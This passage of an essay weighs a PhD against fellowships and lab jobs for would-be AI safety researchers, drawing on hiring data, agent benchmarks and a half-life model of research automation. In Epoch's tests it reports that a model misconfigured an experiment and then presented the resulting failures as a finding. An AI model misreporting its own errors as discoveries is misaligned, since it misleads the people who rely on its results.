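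MATS concluded that research taste may be the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Employers wanted people who could find promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Gleave says a good PhD teaches something close to this. The employers didn't say whether PhD graduates had enough research taste, and nobody appears to have tested whether they have more of it than people who spent the same years in industry.

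Many employers expected AI to make judgement even scarcer. They had found that experienced engineers got much more out of coding agents because these engineers could tell when code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. They still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years.

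These forecasts are a poor basis for planning a five-year PhD. In 2024, employers' predictions about what they would need later conflicted. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 study had held up. He thought the three types still made sense but that demand was shifting, with some labs now looking for Iterators with exceptional research taste.

Anthropic has since changed some of its recruitment in the direction the employers expected. In November 2026, it invited professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months, with no background in machine learning required. The company reasons that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more as models improve, and that senior people in other fields often already have it. Residents get a mentor, time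 to study and pay equivalent to $350,000–$500,000 a year.

If Anthropic is right that research taste partly carries over between fields, a good PhD in physics could be useful preparation for AI safety. But the residency is for people who have already led ambitious work, which few new PhDs have done. Residents also choose from problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so the company isn't assuming that a successful physicist will immediately know which safety questions matter.

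Anthropic has also raised the advertised salary range for its main alignment role, from $315,000–$340,000 in an earlier version of the advertisement to $350,000–$500,000 by the end of June 2026. The company may have had to offer more to compete for experienced people, or it may have widened the range to hire more senior ones.

### What fellows do afterwards

Fellowships let people without a PhD show employers what they can do, and many go on to work in AI safety. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied (46 percent of the alumni), 40 percent had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40 percent a master's and 20 percent a PhD.

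Of the respondents, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or on keeping AI systems under control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Together they made up 78 percent, or about 56 people, but alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. The true share would be 36 percent if none of the roughly 85 people who didn't reply were doing this work, and 90 percent if all of them were.

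Independent research also isn't the same as a job. About 39 respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job. Of those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer, or at most about 25 people. One respondent had spent years applying for safety positions and found short-term grants too stressful.

Some fellows used MATS as part of a PhD or as a way to leave one. One went back to Imperial College London to turn an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project. Another was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. A third said that taking time away for work unrelated to the thesis had slightly damaged their relationship with their supervisor. That is a good reason for a PhD student considering a fellowship to talk to their supervisor before applying and ask whether any of the work could go into the thesis.

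A former machine learning engineer thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. This fits the employers' view that people learn production engineering mainly in companies.

Alumni valued the people they met at MATS more than anything else the programme offered. Of the respondents, 82 percent said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. The least useful mentors tended to have little time or little mentoring experience, so well-known mentors were not always useful. Mentors from frontier labs were among the most useful.

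MATS alumni thought the programme had helped their research too. Some 68 percent had published alignment research during or after it, and 78 percent said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, though people find it hard to judge what they would have done otherwise. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which may impress a safety researcher more than a university hiring committee.

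A larger dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships, though many of the fellowships prepare people for policy work or journalism. About a third of the people were from MATS. According to their profiles, 11 percent of the full group had gone on to another fellowship, as had 7 percent of those from MATS. By a rough estimate, 30 of the 647 worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Critics of the labs might consider this a harm of the fellowships, though someone who believes that engineers can later transfer to safety might see it as a benefit.

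Because of selection effects, this evidence doesn't show whether a fellowship, a PhD or a lab job would give a particular person the best chance of becoming a good safety researcher. No study seems to have tracked similar people who took different routes.

MATS could help answer part of this question with its own applications. Suppose it accepted every applicant who scored at least 80 points and rejected the rest. People who scored 79 and 81 would be much alike, so a large difference in their careers three years later would probably be due to the fellowship. Miserocchi and colleagues used conference reviews in a similar way to study accepted and rejected papers. But with only a few dozen people near the cutoff, the fellowship's effect would have to be large to be distinguishable from chance.

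Comparing PhDs with lab jobs would be harder, because few people get both kinds of offer in the same year. A researcher could ask supervisors and hiring managers to record everyone who does, then follow them for ten years. But both routes could have changed by then, so the results might not be much use.

### The fall in junior hiring

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that the company gave junior staff a smaller share of its technical jobs as it used more AI agents. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27 percent of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent.

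The number of junior jobs fell by less than these shares suggest, and may not have fallen at all, because Anthropic tripled in size over the year. If its technical hiring had also tripled, say from 100 people to 300, it would have hired 27 juniors in both periods. If technical hiring had only doubled, it would have hired 18 juniors in the second period. Far more people probably wanted to work there by 2026, so a junior applicant's chances could have got much worse even if the number of junior jobs stayed the same.

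Promotions of junior engineers may explain part of the fall among existing staff, but they can't explain the fall among new hires.

Managers' answers are more direct evidence that AI played a part. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But managers have to guess how many people they would have hired without AI.

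Supervision also seems to be part of the reason here. By August 2026, agents were working six hours under employees' direction for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A junior employee who needs regular help competes with the agents for senior colleagues' attention. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan.

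Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar explanation in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He said experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work. Anthropic now hires more people with long experience because, in his words, "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

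Outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and evidence that its product can do the work of junior engineers might appeal to investors. The company had also become richer and better known, so it could attract senior people who might have turned it down in 2024. Hiring them would have reduced the share of juniors even without coding agents.

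The report covers all technical departments and doesn't give separate figures for safety research. Safety teams may have kept more places for beginners, since Anthropic still runs a fellowship for them. But a fellow who wants to stay afterwards has to compete for a permanent job.

Evidence from other employers suggests that the problem extends beyond Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Stanford researchers found a 13 percent decline in employment, relative to other workers, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Because the decline is relative, the number of young people in those jobs did not necessarily fall by 13 percent.

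*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes a later study of recent graduates by economists affiliated with the US Census Bureau. Graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, including computer science, were 5 percentage points less likely to find work straight after university than before ChatGPT, and their initial earnings were 13 percent lower. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that usually hire these graduates, and the rest came from more of them working in lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. The effects shrank as graduates spent longer in work, but the economists don't yet know how long they will last.

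Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who also worked on the company's hiring report, said in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as a whole (Fortune, 2026). Unemployment was only 4.2 percent in June. Both findings can be right, because new computer science graduates are such a small part of the workforce that even a severe problem for them would hardly change the national figure.

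A weaker job market for new graduates reduces the income they give up by doing a PhD. Suppose a graduate could once have earned $100,000 in a first software job and can now earn $87,000. By choosing a PhD at Stanford, where the minimum pay is $58,460, that person would once have given up about $41,500 in the first year and would now give up about $28,500. More graduates may therefore apply, increasing competition for PhD places.

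Gleave's suggestion of working as a research contributor for a year or two before a PhD also becomes harder to follow. A new graduate who can't get one of the remaining junior jobs at a frontier lab has to compare a PhD with a fellowship, a smaller safety organisation or an ordinary engineering job. An engineering job would still teach someone to work on a large shared codebase, a skill Teichman's interviewees wanted, but the graduate would need to find a safety mentor elsewhere.

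## AI research automation and the length of a PhD

Many of the employers MATS interviewed expected AI to take over technical work and make good judgement scarcer. OpenAI and two organisations that study AI progress, Epoch AI and METR, have since measured how well AI does different parts of research. Their results can help an applicant decide which skills to learn and estimate whether those skills will still be useful at the end of a PhD.

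### What agents finish without help

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

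A research project contains many such tasks. If five shorter tasks each had an independent 46 percent chance of success, agents would finish all five unaided only 2 percent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because an agent that succeeds at one part of a project is more likely to succeed at the next. But someone still has to notice when the agent goes wrong. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

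Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give agents. People who trust agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents produced more output at every stage in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. People set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

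This doesn't prove that agents plan badly, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may want to keep the most interesting part of the job for themselves. Better evidence comes from tests in which people asked models to make research decisions and then checked the results.

### Tests of research judgement

Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's regular work, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

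The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, a mistake that a decent supervisor would probably have caught within minutes.

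Newer models did not close the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model usually got it right on the first try. Epoch is a single small organisation, and its work differs from experiments on model safety.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, on longer and more open-ended tasks than it had used before. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at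 scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result is particularly relevant to AI safety because designing good evaluations is a large part of the field.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) saw similar problems in Claude Mythos 5, which chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects that take several weeks.

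Progress is much faster on tasks with clear goals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on such tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been roughly 1.2 times as fast as before.

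Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, it got a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Anthropic also had more staff and compute, so the estimate doesn't mean that each of its researchers became twice as productive.

### Engineering skill and research taste

Models may be better at coding than at judgement partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, so companies have little feedback for training judgement.

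Conceptual work isn't necessarily safe from automation. A computer can check a formal proof, so a student who works on safety theory may face stronger competition from AI than one who designs evaluations.

Faster coding makes the other parts of research more important. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half spent coding and half spent deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents make coding five times as fast, the project takes six weeks, with only one spent coding. A researcher who is twice as fast at coding as their colleagues saves two and a half weeks without agents, but only half a week with agents. A researcher who needs a fifth less time for deciding and interpreting saves a week in either case, but with agents that week is a sixth of the project instead of a tenth.

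Even with infinitely fast coding, this project would take at least five weeks. Commenters on a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the same limit. One wrote that easier coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

This seems to make research taste more valuable relative to ordinary experimental coding, and so to strengthen Gleave's case for a good PhD. But OpenAI's agents did worst on the code that runs models for users, which is close to the production engineering that labs find scarce. And a PhD student who never learns to recognise badly designed code may not notice when an agent has ruined an experiment.

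Students also have much less money for agents than OpenAI researchers do, so they may get less practice directing many at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Someone who joins a lab will learn early which tasks to delegate and how to check the results, and that may become an important part of research taste.

### AI writing in dissertations

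Students have traditionally learned to judge research by doing a lot of it, including the tedious parts. If AI does those parts, students may learn less from a PhD than they used to. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, looked for signs of this in the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned science and engineering PhDs in the United States between 2019 and May 2026.

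The researchers ran every dissertation's abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. They also tested a random sample of full dissertations to check that AI writing in the abstract predicted AI writing in the rest. They then used LinkedIn profiles to see what jobs the graduates took.

The program found AI writing in 29 percent of the dissertations filed in 2026 and in essentially none from before 2023. This suggests that it does not often mislabel human writing as AI writing, because most of the earlier students graduated before language models could write a passable abstract. Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

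Among graduates of the same programme and year, those whose dissertations contained AI-written text were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Gross and colleagues treat career outcomes as a possible sign of how well someone was trained. They argue that people often find the flaws in their logic when they have to write it down precisely, so students who let AI do the writing may miss some of what a PhD is supposed to teach.

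The link with careers is weak evidence for this. A student with an industry job offer has little reason to polish a thesis that the employer won't read, so the choice of career may come before the use of AI. The pattern was strongest among students from the United States, who are less likely than others to need help with English. For them, AI writing may be a better sign of lost interest in the thesis, but they could have lost interest because they were leaving academia. In computer science, going into industry isn't a sign of bad training, since most new PhDs do it.

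A machine learning student could also have learned a great deal from writing the thesis papers and then used AI only for the abstract. The study can't distinguish this student from one who used AI throughout. Gross and colleagues themselves used AI to draft some passages, which they then substantially rewrote.

A stronger test would measure skill directly. Researchers could give students a flawed experiment at the start of the PhD and another near the end, and see whether those who had delegated more writing improved less at finding flaws. They could do the same with junior staff at frontier labs, who have more opportunities to delegate.

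Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist who did early work on diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators), objects to using AI for first drafts. In a June 2026 talk at Stanford, published in edited form in Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), he said that people who outsource their writing also outsource their thinking, and encouraged them to ask AI for objections and errors instead. He is much more relaxed about code, and says he now writes hardly any and seldom reads it. But he still expects students to understand what their code does and to question the results. He compares Claude to an extremely capable and willing graduate student who still has poor research intuition.

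### Whether the plan is too long

Sohl-Dickstein's talk grew out of a conversation with a strong graduate student, who said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people at most mental work, might arrive within three years. A few minutes later, the student described a plan to finish the PhD in a few years, do a postdoc and then apply for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein thought that anyone who believed AGI might be that close should change such a plan.

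He warned that a researcher may spend two years on a result that someone else could beat with a single prompt to the latest model. He recommended focused projects that move fast and benefit as models improve, and said AI safety has many important problems that nobody has yet defined clearly. He also argued that a conventional academic career isn't as safe as it looks, because a change this large would disrupt every career.

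MIT professor Phillip Isola responds to the same worry by writing that a PhD student's job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, so when the frontier moves, the student can move with it. He also expects that becoming an expert will take people almost as long as it does now, however fast the tools become, and that society will need people who understand each part of a problem deeply.

*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) similarly argues, in reply to Sohl-Dickstein, that if nobody trains for years in a subject, the people overseeing AI won't know enough to correct it. This is a good reason for society to want experts, but a student could also become one at a company.

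Isola cites Sohl-Dickstein with approval on the value of work that matters soon, but they disagree about whether a five-year PhD commits someone to a five-year plan. It largely does for a European student whose professor chose the topic before advertising the post, but not for a student with a scholarship and a relaxed supervisor. Companies can change direction even faster than students, but the company decides when.

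OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about six months into a PhD that starts in September 2027, though it describes a system that works under human supervision. It says it has already reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But by October, its agents were still failing to finish most half-day tasks without help. OpenAI could therefore meet its 2028 goal too while people still have plenty of useful research to do.

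METR's earlier measurements showed that the length of task a frontier model could complete was doubling every four months, as Newsroom America reports. If that continued through a five-year PhD, the length would double 15 times, which would take a model from tasks that take a person four hours to tasks that take about 65 working years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or how much it applies to work that a computer can't check. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that, if trends held, agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in less than a decade.

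### A simple calculation

A rough calculation shows how much the choice depends on when human research stops being useful. Suppose this happens at an unknown time with a half-life of h years, so there is a 50 percent chance that it happens within h years and a 75 percent chance within 2h. Until then, someone who takes a job produces one unit of useful work a year, while someone who does a PhD produces f units a year for T years and m units a year afterwards.

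The chance that human research is still useful when the PhD ends is s = 2^(−T/h). Of the useful years a researcher can expect, a share of 1−s comes during the PhD and s comes after it. The PhD therefore leads to more useful work in total when **f(1−s) + ms > 1**.

A student in a five-year PhD might be 60 percent as productive as they would have been in the job, because of courses, teaching and time spent learning. With a half-life of three years, s is 0.315. The PhD years contribute 0.6 × 0.685 = 0.411, so the later years have to contribute at least 0.589. This means m has to be at least 0.589 / 0.315, or about 1.9, so the graduate has to be almost twice as productive as they would have been without the PhD.

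| Half-life (h) | Chance that human research is still useful after five years | m needed: five-year PhD, f = 0.6 | m needed: three-year PhD, f = 0.6 | m needed: five-year PhD, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 31% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 years | 10% | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

If the half-life is 1.5 years, someone who starts in September 2027 faces an even chance that human research will have stopped being useful by March 2029, a year after OpenAI's target. A five-year PhD would have to make them 4.6 times as productive to be worthwhile, and few PhDs could, so a good job is generally the better choice for someone who expects such a short half-life. If the half-life is ten years, a modest improvement in productivity is enough to justify the PhD.

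Nobody has measured m, but we can guess at its parts. Suppose a PhD raises someone's chance of becoming a research lead from 20 to 50 percent, and a lead is worth three contributors. The average graduate is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 contributors, compared with 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 without the PhD, so m is about 1.4. That clearly justifies a five-year PhD if the half-life is ten years, but not if it is three. If a lead is worth ten contributors, m is almost 2, and the PhD is slightly better even if the half-life is three years.

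The alternative to a PhD matters just as much. The 0.6 figure is based on a job in which the person does useful safety research from the start. A graduate without such an offer may have to choose between a PhD and ordinary software work. If they would do more for safety as a PhD student than as a software engineer, f is above 1, and the PhD is better for any half-life as long as it doesn't make them less useful later.

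People also learn in jobs. Suppose an employee's output doubles steadily over five years and then levels off, and a PhD student always produces 60 percent as much as the employee would. With a half-life of three years, the graduate needs to be only 1.6 times as productive as the employee, because more of the useful work now comes later. But the employee's output has doubled by then, so the graduate has to produce 3.2 times as much as a new employee. A PhD under a poor supervisor is unlikely to achieve that, though the required productivity is much lower if the alternative is a job on a team that teaches nothing.

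The calculation also values every year of work equally. Sohl-Dickstein expects a period in which one person with a team of agents can do in a week what used to take years, followed by one in which people can add little to what AI does alone. If better tools raised everyone's output by 10 percent a year, the m needed with a three-year half-life would fall from 1.9 to 1.4, because later years would count for more. But safety research may be worth more before the most dangerous systems exist. If its value fell by 10 percent a year instead, the m needed would be about 2.8.

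### Leaving early and starting later

A student doesn't have to commit to all five years at the start. With a three-year half-life, someone can expect about 4.3 useful years of research. A student who leaves after two years, having learned nothing more than they would have in a job, loses the equivalent of about eight months of that, compared with about 14 months for a student who finishes the PhD and learns nothing extra.

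The decision to leave depends on what the remaining years would add. Suppose that after two years a student has learned enough to be 1.3 times as productive in a job as they would have been without the PhD. If they stay, they will keep producing 0.6 units a year for three more years. With the same half-life, staying makes sense only if the finished PhD would make them more than twice as productive. A student who has learned quickly may have a good reason to leave, especially if their supervisor has little more to teach them.

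However, this assumes a suitable job is available. Labs now hire fewer junior people, and someone who leaves without a degree or a strong recommendation may struggle to get hired. A student who thinks they might leave could aim to finish one good paper in the first two years and do an internship, so that people outside their research group know their work.

Waiting is also sensible for some people. An applicant with a good job offer from a safety team in December 2026 can accept it and apply for a PhD two years later, when they will know what OpenAI has achieved and have a better idea of how much their managers teach them. Someone with only a PhD offer can start in September 2027 and reconsider at the end of the first year.

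By then, evidence about whether people or agents choose the experiments would be more informative than an announcement that OpenAI has built an automated researcher. If agents regularly proposed research directions that experienced safety researchers adopted, and the results held up, training in research taste would have lost much of its value. If agents still mistook the effect of a badly set output limit for a discovery, there would remain a strong case for learning to notice such mistakes.
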